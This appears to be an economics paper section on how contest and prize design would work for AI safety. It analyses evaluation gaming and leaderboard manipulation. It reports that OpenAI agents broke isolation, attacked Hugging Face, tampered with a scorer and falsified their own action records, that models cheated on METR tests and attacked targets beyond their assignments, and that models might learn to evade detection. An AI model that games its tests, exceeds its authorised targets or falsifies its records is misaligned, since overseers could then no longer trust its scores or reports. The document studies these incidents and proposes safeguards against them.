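Auction models of contests usually assume that entrants know their own abilities or costs. CIRCA also assumes that a developer's own tests predict, on average, what the regulator will find. Both assumptions may be false for developers of AI models.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. It reported that Sol did so in 48 percent of cases and Astra in none. The UK AI Security Institute then tested Astra in its own simulation of difficult cybersecurity tasks. Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 percent, and in 2 of 500 runs when the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access.

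The two tests differ, so the results do not contradict each other. Astra's reasoning also often suggested that the institute's environment might be a simulation, and the institute could not tell how much this affected the model's behavior. But a developer that entered Astra in a contest, relying on its own perfect result, could have been badly surprised.

In the same summer, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour in its own models from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

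In a tournament like Lazear and Rosen's, a developer that is unsure of its own quality will treat much of the result as luck and work less for the same prize. A pass mark may have the opposite effect. If the mark is 80 points and a developer's estimate of its own score is typically off by 5, it has to aim for about 88 to be 95 percent sure of passing, which will probably make its model safer. This does not help if every developer overlooks the same kind of failure, because they will all be overconfident for the same reason.

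Ignorance also removes some of the advantages of a contest. Prizes are supposed to lead the most capable developers to enter, but developers that misjudge their models will decide badly whether to enter. A sponsor that wants to handicap the strongest entrant has no reliable way to identify it.

### Entries that act on the scorer

Unlike a bridge, an AI agent may be able to alter its own test, because it may have access to the computer that runs it. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as any attempt to exploit faults in the test or use methods that the task forbids. In some of these attempts, Sol tried to uncover hidden tests or the expected answer.

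METR had meant to estimate Sol's "50 percent time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes half the time. The answer depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

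METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The middle figure has a 95 percent confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because discarding the attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. In a contest, Sol's ranking could depend on a rule about cheating that the sponsor had barely considered.

The Hugging Face incident was much more serious. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work in isolation on a cybersecurity benchmark. They found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and organised projects to deceive or tamper with the automated scorer. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scorer worked, rather than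 to steal the answers.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks, which the benchmark's designers had included by mistake. The agents had worked out the answers that the scorer would accept, but they wrongly assumed that it would also check how they had obtained them, so they looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found such falsification, always on a small scale, in about 7 percent of the records it examined. Judges who rely on an agent's own record to detect cheating cannot fully trust that record.

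In the worked example above, the lab chose how much to game. In this case, nothing in METR's account suggests that anyone at OpenAI told the agents to attack the scorer. An honest developer can therefore submit an entry that games the test, without putting any effort into the gaming. Besides threatening to punish dishonest developers, the sponsor would have to hold developers responsible for what their models do during the test, so that they have a reason to train the cheating out.

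Gray Swan tested how often models exploited gaps in 25 scenarios instead of completing the task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports rates of 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. This suggests that developers can reduce cheating considerably. But a model that detects a trap can avoid it and still cheat elsewhere. peralice found that Fable 5.2 rarely took the forbidden shortcuts in most of her team's tests but exploited a flaw in an ordinary benchmark task.

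METR found Sol's obvious misconduct somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had detected and shared it. METR might become more worried if later models showed far fewer faults, since those models could have learned to avoid detection. A prize for low rates of observed misbehaviour would reward concealment as much as good behaviour.

### Weaker prizes and coarser scores

The simplest fix is to pay less for the score. In the worked example, reducing *b* from 2 to 0.5 raises real effort from 0 to 1.5. This reduces what a developer gains from gaming when the five assumptions fail, but it doesn't restore any of them. If they do hold, paying less gives up a lot of real effort, since a lab that could not game would supply 3 units at *b* = 2.

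The sponsor may not control the strength of the incentive either. If customers choose models by the same score, developers may already earn more than 0.5 a point from commercial competition, and adding a prize would make matters worse.

Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can also encourage a task by reducing the rewards for whatever competes with it. They use this to explain why firms should restrict employees' outside activities most when the employees' main work is hard to measure. A limit on the pace of AI development would likewise reduce what a developer gives up by working on safety, without tying payment to a score.

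They also recommend separating tasks by how easy they are to measure, so that one worker does the measurable tasks under strong incentives and another does the rest for steadier pay. A sponsor could pay outsiders generously for attacks that judges can verify, and pay researchers a fixed salary to work on less measurable problems. This is harder to arrange inside a single developer, where the same managers decide how to divide compute between the two kinds of work.

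Coarser scores weaken the incentive only above a certain level. Suppose the sponsor in the example pays a fixed sum for any score of at least 1.5 and nothing extra for exceeding it. The lab does best to reach 1.5 through real effort alone, and a larger sum doesn't tempt it to game, because extra points earn nothing. But if the sponsor sets the threshold at 9, the lab does best with 3 units of gaming and no real effort, the same result as with *b* = 2, so the sponsor has to choose a threshold that real effort can reach.

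Broad grading bands also make it somewhat more reasonable to assume that the score reflects harm, because the sponsor no longer pays for differences that could be due to luck. In a test of 1,000 trials, judges might reasonably give the same grade to models with no failures and models with one. But a developer well inside a band has no reason to improve, and one just below a boundary has a strong reason to game the test to cross it.

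### Audits and deferred payment

Random audits reduce the reward for gaming. Suppose the sponsor in the example closely examines a random half of the entries and removes every point that came from gaming. A unit of gaming then adds 1.5 points on average instead of 3. At *b* = 2 the lab stops gaming and supplies 3 units of real effort, and its score falls from 9 to 3, all of it from real effort. If the sponsor also deducts another 3 points for each unit of gaming it finds, it needs to audit only a quarter of entries for the same effect. If its auditors find only half of the gaming, it has to audit twice as many entries.

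An audit can make it reasonable again to assume that entries do not tamper with the scorer, if auditors examine what a model did during the test as well as the result. It can do the same for the assumption that the tested system behaves like the deployed one only if auditors also sample real use. Sharing the findings with developers before a contest would give them a better idea of their own quality.

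Audits of this depth are expensive. For the Hugging Face investigation, two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR estimates that the work used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free. The investigators had about 1,300 records to review, each so long that they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

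The auditor also depends on the developer for access. METR did its June evaluation under a confidentiality agreement and acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on private information. METR reports that OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A sponsor that wanted real audits would have to make access a condition of entry and, as Bova and colleagues' model suggests, give auditors a reason to look carefully.

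Deferred payment reduces the need to predict how a model will behave. The sponsor holds back part of the prize until people have used the model for a while, and deducts from it for each serious failure that comes to light. Users' conversations then serve as trials, which helps restore the assumptions that the score samples the harm and that the tested system behaves like the deployed one. A service with 100 million conversations a day produces 3 million trials in about 43 minutes.

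Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis of who should own a business asset provides a rationale for deferred payment. An employee with strong incentives to produce will neglect the long-term value of equipment that belongs to someone else. A contractor who owns the equipment bears any loss in its value, so strong incentives are safer. They cite fast-food chains, where franchisees keep at least 90 percent of sales, whereas managers of otherwise similar company-owned restaurants typically receive no explicit bonus for sales or profit. A deferred payment gives a developer a similar stake in how its model performs over time.

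In the worked example, suppose a deferred payment is worth an extra 1 to the lab for each unit of real effort. Gaming then begins only when *b* exceeds 1, rather than 0.5. At *b* = 1, real effort is 3, three times as much as without the deferred payment. The sponsor can therefore use a stronger immediate prize without doing harm.

Waiting has drawbacks, however. If a developer discounts future money at 15 percent a year, a payment made five years later has to be about twice as large to have the same effect. Developers also replace their models quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra by November, so five years of evidence would concern a product that few people still used. A delay of several months would work better for catching common failures, but might miss rare ones.

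The payment is also risky when failures are rare and severe, since it may depend on a single event. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that giving an agent this kind of stake works best when the agent can tolerate risk and the asset's value does not vary too much. A large company could accept the risk more easily than a small laboratory, which might also be unable to wait for the money. After a catastrophe, losing the held-back prize would be a trivial penalty compared with the harm.

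Deferred payment also depends on someone noticing failures and tracing them to the right model. The developer is often best placed to do this, but it would lose money by reporting what it found. When METR wrote about the Hugging Face incident, it knew that a harsh report might similarly discourage companies from inviting outside investigators again. A sponsor could deduct less for failures that a developer reports itself than for those that others discover, but this would work only if others had a fair chance of discovering the failures a developer didn't report.

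## Experiments and field data on human contestants

Economists have tested many predictions of contest theory on people. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the prizes and the cost of effort, so they can calculate the equilibrium and compare it with what participants do. Field data come from contests in which people do real work for rewards they care about, but researchers usually have to infer effort from results.

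### Effort in the laboratory

*Tournaments and Piece Rates* (Bull, Schotter and Weigelt, 1987) reports one of the earliest laboratory tests of the rank-order tournament. Instead of working, each participant chose a number that stood for effort. A higher number cost more but improved the chance of winning the larger prize. Average choices came close to the equilibrium, but individual choices varied widely, even between identical tournaments. Experiments have also found that choices vary more in tournaments than under an equivalent piece rate, which pays for each unit produced. One likely reason is that contestants, unlike workers on a piece rate, have to guess how hard their rivals will work.

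This variation can raise the total cost of effort. If the cost of effort is its square, two workers who each supply 50 units bear a total cost of 5,000. If one supplies 20 and the other 80, they produce the same amount at a cost of 6,800. Variation also makes small contests hard to predict. If contestants choose 50 units on average, with a standard deviation of 20, the average for a hundred contestants will usually fall within 2 units of 50, but the average for three will often miss by more than 10. A contest among three AI developers could therefore draw much more or less effort than the model predicts, even if the model is right on average.

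In experiments with the other two standard contests, Tullock contests and all-pay auctions, people tend to spend significantly more than the equilibrium amount (Sheremeta, 2013). *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments* (Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti, 2015) adds that in most all-pay auction experiments, the players together spend far more than the prize is worth. However, some experiments on all-pay auctions with only two players find no overspending.

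Overspending also happens outside the laboratory. Boudreau and colleagues cite a study of an online "penny auction", where bidders make nonrefundable payments to stay in. Bidders overspent substantially, and the auctioneers made large profits. A safety sponsor might welcome the extra effort but would be unwise to count on it. If three teams spend a total of $15,000 pursuing a $10,000 prize, they lose $5,000 between them and may not enter again.

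The models are better at predicting whether effort will rise or fall. In a later review, Sheremeta concludes that most such predictions hold in the laboratory despite the overspending, including that an uneven match discourages effort. The experiments that Boudreau and colleagues survey also support two arguments for particular contest designs: tournaments filter out shocks that affect everyone, and contestants work harder when the organiser reduces the differences in their costs of effort. Field results are similar: people perform worse against markedly superior opponents, and the leaders in one sales contest reduced their effort as their lead grew.

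These results support the models' comparisons between contest designs more than their predictions of exact effort levels. For example, the earlier estimate that a safety prize of about $1.1 billion would draw a tenth of developers' effort could be badly wrong even if a larger prize would draw more effort.

### Sabotage

A contestant can also win by making rivals look worse. Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007), in *Tournaments and Office Politics*, studied this with 160 students in groups of eight. Each student spent 30 minutes printing letters, addressing envelopes by hand and stuffing them. A supervisor counted each student's envelopes and rated their quality on a scale from 0 to 1.

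Under the piece rate, students earned $1 for each envelope, multiplied by the quality rating. In the tournament, the student with the highest adjusted output also received $25. In a third version, the supervisor's assessment counted for an eighth of the result, and the other seven students' ratings made up the rest. The students rated one another in every version, but their ratings affected the bonus only in this one. To check whose ratings were honest, the researchers hired a US Postal Service letter carrier to assess all the envelopes independently.

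| Average per student | Piece rate | Tournament | Tournament with peer ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelopes completed | 13.7 | 14.8 | 12.3 |
| Adjusted for quality by the letter carrier | 11.1 | 12.3 | 9.6 |
| Adjusted for quality by the other students | 11.7 | 11.3 | 7.6 |

The $25 bonus raised output by about 8 percent when only the supervisor's assessment counted. When rivals' ratings counted too, output fell below the piece-rate level. For quality-adjusted output, the differences from the piece rate are only marginally significant, but the difference between the two tournaments is much clearer. Carpenter and colleagues reached the same main conclusion in the version they published in 2010, that tournaments increase effort only without office politics.

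Some students cheated openly in the tournament with peer ratings. More than half of the counts of rivals' envelopes were wrong, and nine of them were zero. Students undercounted mainly when the rival had produced more than they had. They also marked down the quality of rivals' work, which is easier to excuse as a matter of opinion. Even in the ordinary tournament, where undercounting gained them nothing, students undercounted their rivals' output by about one envelope on average. Carpenter and colleagues interpret this as an emotional response to competition.

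Most of the fall in output came from students expecting sabotage. Only 60 percent of students in the tournament with peer ratings expected the others to report their output correctly, compared with 89 percent across the whole experiment. Once Carpenter and colleagues accounted for this expectation, the fall in output disappeared. But they asked students what they had expected after the work was over, so some who had done little may have blamed their rivals.

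Even the honest tournament was expensive. The $25 bonus produced about 9.4 extra quality-adjusted envelopes per group and the sponsor paid $34.40 more in total, about $3.70 per extra envelope. The same $25 could have raised the piece rate by about a quarter, which might have drawn more work, but the experiment did not test this.

*Sabotage in Tournaments*, another laboratory experiment, found that both effort and sabotage increased with the gap between the prizes. Calling the destructive option "sabotage" reduced its use. This remedy is easy to apply, but it may work less well on a company whose managers can describe the same conduct as legitimate competition.

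Unlike an experiment in which everyone can count the envelopes, workplaces also depend on tasks that nobody counts, such as helping a colleague. Carpenter and colleagues cite a survey of Australian manufacturing in which workers helped one another less where promotion incentives were strong. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this pattern for unmeasured work, although other differences between the workplaces could also explain the survey result. OscarD describes the same problem in warning that prizes discourage safety researchers from sharing early results.

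### More entrants and a better winner

In Fullerton and McAfee's theory, two competitors are best for many research contests, but sponsors often invite everyone. In 1418, the office in charge of building Florence's cathedral held an open contest for a way to construct its dome. It chose a proposal by Filippo Brunelleschi, a goldsmith and clockmaker, from more than a dozen entries. In 2000, the Canadian mining company Goldcorp offered $500,000 for help in finding gold at a disappointing mine. The more than 1,400 participants identified 44 productive new targets.

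*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) gives examples of well-known contests, but people remember those contests because they succeeded. The paper's own data include failures and mediocre results from 9,661 contests on TopCoder, a platform where programmers compete to solve problems set by the company.

Contestants had 75 minutes to write programs for three problems. Automatic tests checked whether each program was correct, and faster solutions earned more points. TopCoder divided several hundred entrants at a time into virtual rooms of up to 20 and ranked them within each room. Some entrants didn't show up, and the total was rarely a multiple of 20, so most rooms had between 15 and 20 contestants. Boudreau and colleagues could therefore compare rooms of different sizes working on the same problem, after adjusting for contestants'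 skill.

Each additional rival lowered the average score by about 4.6 points, or 1.6 percent of the mean. Going from 15 to 20 contestants would lower it by about 8 percent. The winning score fell by 0.9 points per rival, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Additional contestants weakened everyone's incentives but also added chances of an exceptional solution, and these two effects on the winning score roughly cancelled out.

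The balance depended on the problem. About half each belonged to a single field, such as geometry or simple mathematics, and had a standard solution method. One of these asked how many overlapping playing cards it takes to build a bridge of a given length over the edge of a table, and 82 percent of the 264 programs submitted for it were correct. Other problems combined several fields. One, about passing and shooting in a basketball game, required geometry, graph theory and other mathematics, and only 47 of the 338 people who opened it solved it.

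| Change in score for each extra rival | Average score | Winning score |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in one field | −8.1 | −5.5 |
| Problems combining several fields | −2.3 | +2.2 |

Extra rivals thus worsened the best solution to a routine problem but slightly improved the best solution to an uncertain one. This supports Terwiesch and Xu's argument for large contests, but the gain is modest, since five more rivals would add about 11 points to the winning score. A sponsor would also have to pay to check more entries, a cost that TopCoder's automatic tests kept low.

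TopCoder also made use of rivals' hostility. After the programming phase, contestants could inspect one another's programs and submit a test they expected a rival's program to fail. If the program failed, the challenger gained 50 points and the rival lost all the points for that problem. If it passed, the challenger lost 25. Counting only the challenger's own points, an attack was worthwhile if its chance of success was more than one in three. The computer checked every claim, so a programmer could not harm a rival by lying, as the students with their envelopes could. TopCoder then added each successful test to the set it ran on everyone's programs.

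### Which contestants respond

The average response to rivals can conceal opposite reactions among contestants. In their 2015 paper, Boudreau and colleagues studied how the response depends on skill, using a smaller set of 755 TopCoder contests with cash prizes, held between 2005 and 2007, with 2,775 contestants. TopCoder assigned the contestants to rooms at random and rated their skill based on past results.

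Moldovanu and Sela's model predicts three responses to an additional rival. The weakest contestants barely change their effort, because they have almost no chance of winning anyway. Those in the middle work less, because they already face many close competitors and another one makes hard work less worthwhile. The most able work harder to stay ahead, because they expect to gain enough from the contest to justify the extra effort.

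As the number of contestants in a room rose from 17 to 19, the weakest scored about the same, those in the middle scored worse, and roughly the top 5 percent, about one person in a room of 19, scored better. The 2011 study had found that high scores fell more than low ones as the number of rivals increased. The two findings can both be true because the 2011 study grouped results by score, not contestants by skill.

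Boudreau and colleagues then fitted the model to the data and used it to simulate other designs. Enlarging a room from 14 to 25 contestants lowers the average score by 41 points but raises the most able contestant's score by 386. If the sponsor increases the prize money in proportion to the number of contestants, the average rises by 113 points instead. These are extrapolations, since almost all the real rooms had 15 to 20 people.

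They also simulated dividing contestants into leagues by skill. With four leagues instead of one, the most skilled contestants in the top league gain about 1,500 points, and those in the bottom league gain up to 268. But contestants who become the weakest in a stronger league do worse, because nobody below them is trying to catch up. TopCoder could set up leagues because it had years of results to sort people by, which is the kind of information Lazear and Rosen thought an organiser would need.

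A sponsor with two leagues must also decide how to divide the money between them. Giving the upper league seven times as much as the lower, instead of an equal amount, raises the upper league's average by 121 points and reduces the lower league's by 73. The most able contestant gains 1,226 points, which would otherwise require prizes at least 66 percent larger. This suits a sponsor looking for one excellent program, but not a safety sponsor that cares about the worst models in use, because most of the losses are among the weaker contestants.

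### Cash and reputation

TopCoder's contestants competed for money and for a high public rating, which companies such as Google and Microsoft used in recruitment. Only about a third of the contests in the 2011 study offered cash. In the contests without cash, each extra rival lowered the average score by 5.7 points, about as much as in the whole sample. TopCoder's executives also told Boudreau and colleagues that they saw little difference in performance between contests with and without cash prizes.

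The fitted model in the 2015 study estimates what each rank was worth to contestants. TopCoder paid cash only to the first two in a room, but the largest drop in value, 37 percent of the value of winning, came between tenth place and eleventh. The drop between first and second was only about 17 percent, although that estimate is much less precise. Finishing in the top half of a room of about 19 people apparently mattered a good deal. The model also suggests that contestants would have scored about 138 points, half the average, without any reward for rank.

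This is encouraging for a sponsor that wants to use public rankings or medals instead of large prizes. But TopCoder's ratings were valuable because employers trusted them, and the executives thought cash mattered less once the platform had become well known. A new safety award would not have that reputation, so it might need substantial prize money for its first few years, or a customer or regulator that promised to take notice of the winners.

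### From programmers to AI developers

Like TopCoder's programmers, people who enter red-team contests and research competitions work alone or in small teams, choose which contests to enter, and can often prove that they have succeeded. The TopCoder results therefore suggest that sponsors of these contests should match the number of contestants to the problem. A sponsor may do best with a few contestants if it wants familiar attacks run on a new model, but should probably let everyone enter if it wants a kind of attack nobody has thought of.

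Frontier developers are much less like these programmers. There are fewer of them, so one more entrant changes the odds more. Adding an eighteenth contestant to a room of 17 equally able ones reduces each one's chance of winning from 5.9 to 5.6 percent, while adding a fourth developer to a field of three equals reduces it from 33 to 25 percent. The effect on effort could be much larger than at TopCoder, but how much larger cannot be estimated from its data. Developers also differ greatly in resources. The evidence that people try less hard against superior opponents supports the models' prediction that small developers will often give up, although companies may not react as individuals do.

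Sabotage is a danger if developers help to judge one another. Bornstein and colleagues suggest a common pool of test data, but a developer that contributed to it would have a reason to choose questions that its own model answers well and its rivals' models answer badly. Rivals that expected this might put less effort into safety, as the students did with their envelopes. TopCoder guarded against sabotage by verifying every attack by computer. A regulator could do the same for an attack that makes an agent reveal a password, but not for a dispute over whether a chatbot's medical advice is too cautious.

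Developers also have far more at stake outside the contest. A TopCoder programmer gives up 75 minutes, and the prize, a good rating and a better job all depend on the program's score. A developer that moves effort to safety, by contrast, may fall behind its commercial rivals. None of the experiments or TopCoder contests described here made contestants choose between the prize and a much larger reward for doing something else.

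## What model leaderboards show about developers' behaviour

Frontier developers rarely compete for safety prizes, but they do compete for places on public leaderboards, where the reward is reputation and sales. The best-known leaderboards measure how capable or well liked a model is. They can show what kinds of effort developers choose when they want a better score, but not how much safety work a safety ranking would draw.

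The most closely studied leaderboard is Chatbot Arena, which began as an academic project in 2023 and was later renamed LMArena, then Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula in which one model's chance of beating another depends only on the gap between their scores. The top models' scores are very close. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that the first-ranked model wins only 58 percent of votes against the 20th. On Arena's scale, that is a lead of about 56 points, or roughly 3 points per place on average.

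### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million of these votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that a few large developers had tested many unreleased versions of their models on the site and published only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before it released Llama 4. The version on the leaderboard was not necessarily the one customers could use.

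Large developers also received more of the data. Singh and colleagues estimate that models from Google and OpenAI received 19.2 and 20.4 percent of it, respectively, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7 percent. When they increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent.

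LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. It says that LMArena had published its policy on pre-release testing in March 2024 and that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for. It also says that LMArena had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, which employs several of the study's researchers. Singh and colleagues explain in their paper that Cohere did no private testing until they began measuring the benefits of such testing.

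Part of the disagreement over data is about definitions. LMArena objects to a figure of about 9 percent for open models and gives 40.9 percent instead, but the lower figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding open-weight models brings Singh and colleagues' total to 38.6 percent, close to LMArena's. LMArena's objection to the training experiment is more serious. ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge, so a higher win rate there does not prove that people would vote for the model more often.

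Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Singh and colleagues began their study after Cohere noticed that one of its models was receiving few votes, and LMArena was defending its product. LMArena's operators do not dispute that large developers tested many versions before release. They argue that the testing is useful, and The Decoder quotes them as calling it "a positive thing" if it helps models suit millions of people's preferences. That argument is reasonable if the versions really differ and users can judge what matters. But votes would be a poor guide to safety, because users may like a model that flatters them and will seldom see a rare but dangerous failure.

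### Why the best of many tries looks too good

Suppose a developer submits 27 equally good versions of a model, each of which would win half its votes against typical rivals in the long run. With 3,000 votes each, luck typically moves a version's win rate by about 0.9 percentage points, or 6 points on Arena's scale. The luckiest of the 27 will on average score about 13 points too high. If the developer publishes that score and withdraws the other 26, the developer climbs the leaderboard without improving the model.

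LMArena puts the effect at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and calls it minimal. It says a claim of more than 100 points came from a simulation whose noise level the researchers chose arbitrarily. The smaller figure is much more plausible, but with the top models about 3 points apart, even 11 points would move a model up nearly four places.

New votes gradually correct the error. The operators promised that if the site had tested more than ten models in parallel before release, it would mark the score as "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes. In the example, about 8 of the 13 extra points would remain after those 2,000 votes if the old votes still counted, but the expected error would disappear if the site discarded them.

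Luck also inflates the top score when each developer submits only one model, because the leader is more likely than the others to have been lucky. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates the size of this "winner's curse". In one case, the researchers compared 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software engineering tasks. They drew 268 tasks at random, allowing repeats, ranked the models again and recorded how far the new winner's score exceeded its score on the full set. They repeated this 5,000 times, averaged the excess, and scaled it down because a test of 500 tasks is less noisy than one of 268.

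The correction lowers the score of the two models tied for first from 79.2 to 78.3 percent. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the 0.9-point correction. A developer that announced one of these small records may have had a slightly better model or may have scored higher by chance. Xu and colleagues put 13 models in the leading group because the test could not reliably separate them. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

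Keeping the questions secret doesn't solve this problem, since a model can be lucky on questions that nobody has seen. A longer test helps, but by Xu and colleagues' formula, halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks, or 2,000 instead of 500.

Rankings based on votes can be even more sensitive to small changes. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, found that reversing three of 57,477 votes changed the top model in one set of Arena data. They chose the three for maximum effect, but random changes did little to the overall ranking. When they required one model to overtake its neighbour by more than the statistical uncertainty, they needed about 13 times as many changes on average.

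A model's rank can also change when other models join the leaderboard. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, simulated this with about 100,000 public votes. Adding copies of a suitable third model typically raised a chosen model by one to seven places, and in one case from 19th to fourth. A dishonest developer could gain this way, but the paper does not report that any developer has tried it.

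### Training for the test

Developers can also raise a score by training for the kind of task on the test, even without seeing the questions. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) model this as a contest in *Leaderboard Incentives*. Each developer's model has a fixed underlying quality. The developer can pay for extra training that raises only its benchmark score, and its reward depends on its rank. They find that under current practice there is generally no equilibrium in which every developer settles on a definite amount of extra training.

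In an invented example, developer A's model would score 71 without extra training and developer B's would score 70. Each additional point costs $1 million, and first place is worth $10 million. This is an all-pay auction in which A has a small head start. As in one with no head start, neither developer can settle on a fixed amount to spend.

If the developers choose their spending at random, the leaderboard draws a lot of effort, with average spending of $9 million in total. But B, which has the worse model, finishes first 49.5 percent of the time, so the ranking gives almost no information about which model is better.

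If A started 11 points ahead instead, B would have to spend more than the prize was worth to catch up, so neither would do extra training and the ranking would be correct. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that the ranking follows underlying quality whenever an equilibrium of definite choices exists. But such an equilibrium often does not exist when competitors are close.

As a remedy, they propose that the leaderboard train every model on the same task-specific data before testing it, a method called "tune-before-test". Early training of this kind raises a score much more than later training does, so a developer has to spend heavily to gain further. If another point cost $20 million in the example, B would no longer try to overtake. Chen and colleagues tried the method on Qwen2.5 models. After the tester had trained the models for 3,000 steps, a developer would have needed at least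 384,668 more steps to change the ranking.

Tune-before-test would suit a safety ranking badly. It measures how well models perform after they have all had the same preparation, but users need to know how safely a model behaves as sold. If a tester trained every chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, that training would erase the difference between developers that had already done this work and those that had not. The theory also counts developers' extra training as pure waste, whereas a safety sponsor wants some of the effort that Chen and colleagues are trying to prevent, provided it makes models safer as well as raising their scores.

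A more blatant method is to train on the test questions themselves. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculate how many parts of a benchmark a developer would have to train on to reach first place. They treat each part as a voter and each model as a candidate, so that training on a part resembles bribing a voter. The answer depends on how the leaderboard combines the results:

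| Median number of parts needed to reach first place | Ranking by average score | Ranking by average share of rivals beaten |
|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) | 13 | 22 |
| MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | 16 | 44.5 |

Averaging scores makes cheating easier because a huge gain on a few tasks can make up for weakness on the rest. Suppose a model scores 60 on each of ten tasks, or 100 if it has seen the answers, and the leader scores 78. Cheating on five tasks raises the model's average to 80 and puts it first. If models are instead ranked by the average share of rivals they beat on each task, and the model normally beats 30 percent while the leader beats 90 percent, it has to cheat on nine tasks to come first.

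Gordienko and colleagues assume that training on a task puts the model first on that task and leaves its results on the others unchanged. In practice, cheating may fall short of first place or affect other results. Their measure also counts tasks rather than money, so a developer with plenty of compute might afford 22 tasks as easily as 13, though with a greater risk of being caught.

Outsiders can't easily tell how developers divide their effort between real improvement and training for tests. In *Performance Manipulation*, Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026) observed this division more directly among entrants to machine-learning contests on Kaggle, a competition website. They used a language model to identify the techniques in nearly 1,500 submitted programs, and sorted the techniques into creative work and routine work, such as trying many settings until the score rises. The more able contestants did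 at least 50% more creative work than the others, but about the same amount of routine work.

In the accompanying theory, competition drives the weaker contestants to do too much routine work, and concentrating rewards on the top ranks draws more creative work from everyone. Qiu and colleagues vary how sharply rewards rise with rank, so this result does not necessarily conflict with the earlier example, in which a larger payment per point led a lab to game its score. They also find that once AI makes routine work productive enough, routine work replaces creative work entirely and the contest no longer identifies the most able entrants. Their data concern people and predate ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so they are only suggestive about AI developers today.

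### Whether shared rankings make models alike

If every developer aims at the same score, their models might end up with the same strengths and weaknesses. Shared weaknesses would worry a safety sponsor because the models could fail in the same way. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) looked for such similarities in Arena scores for 422 models between March 2024 and September 2026. It compared developers' best models in eight categories, such as coding, mathematics and creative writing, after removing differences in overall strength.

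Developers improved most in the categories where they trailed the leader most. A developer that trailed by 10 more points in a category gained about 4.8 more points there with its next release. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the first- and tenth-ranked models also shrank by 53 percent, and the gap between the first and 50th by 66 percent. By Chen and colleagues' reasoning, narrower gaps should make score-chasing more tempting.

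Yet Raman and colleagues found little evidence that the models had converged on a common profile, though some groups of developers had similar strengths. Google's and Meta's models, for example, were relatively strong in creative writing and relatively weak in coding and mathematics. Some advantages persisted through every quarter, which fits the theory's prediction that developers will keep specialising if each finds different skills easier to develop.

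Raman and colleagues do not claim that leaderboards caused any of this. A developer might work on its weakest category because customers complain about it, or because catching up by copying published methods is easier than extending a lead. The data are consistent with developers trying to improve their ranking, but would probably look much the same if they were trying to win customers.

A single ranking can serve a large minority of users badly. In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) give an example with six models, in which 60 percent of users rank them from *a* to *f* and the other 40 percent rank them in reverse order. The Bradley-Terry ranking puts *a*, *b* and *c* on top, so the minority's three favourites come last. They propose a ranking that gives any sufficiently large group a model it likes near the top. A safety ranking faces a similar difficulty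 when users disagree about what counts as safe. For example, some people want a chatbot to give frank medical advice and others want it to send them to a doctor. A developer that follows the majority will move up even if the majority is wrong.

### How a leaderboard can defend itself

The usual defence against training on the questions is a held-out test, which contestants cannot see before scoring. The scores can still leak information about the answers. Suppose a hidden test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and an entrant submits 100 sheets of random answers. Most will score slightly above or below 50 percent. If the entrant reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below half, then takes the majority answer to each question, the combined sheet will score about 60 percent, even though the entrant has never seen a question and has learned nothing about the subject.

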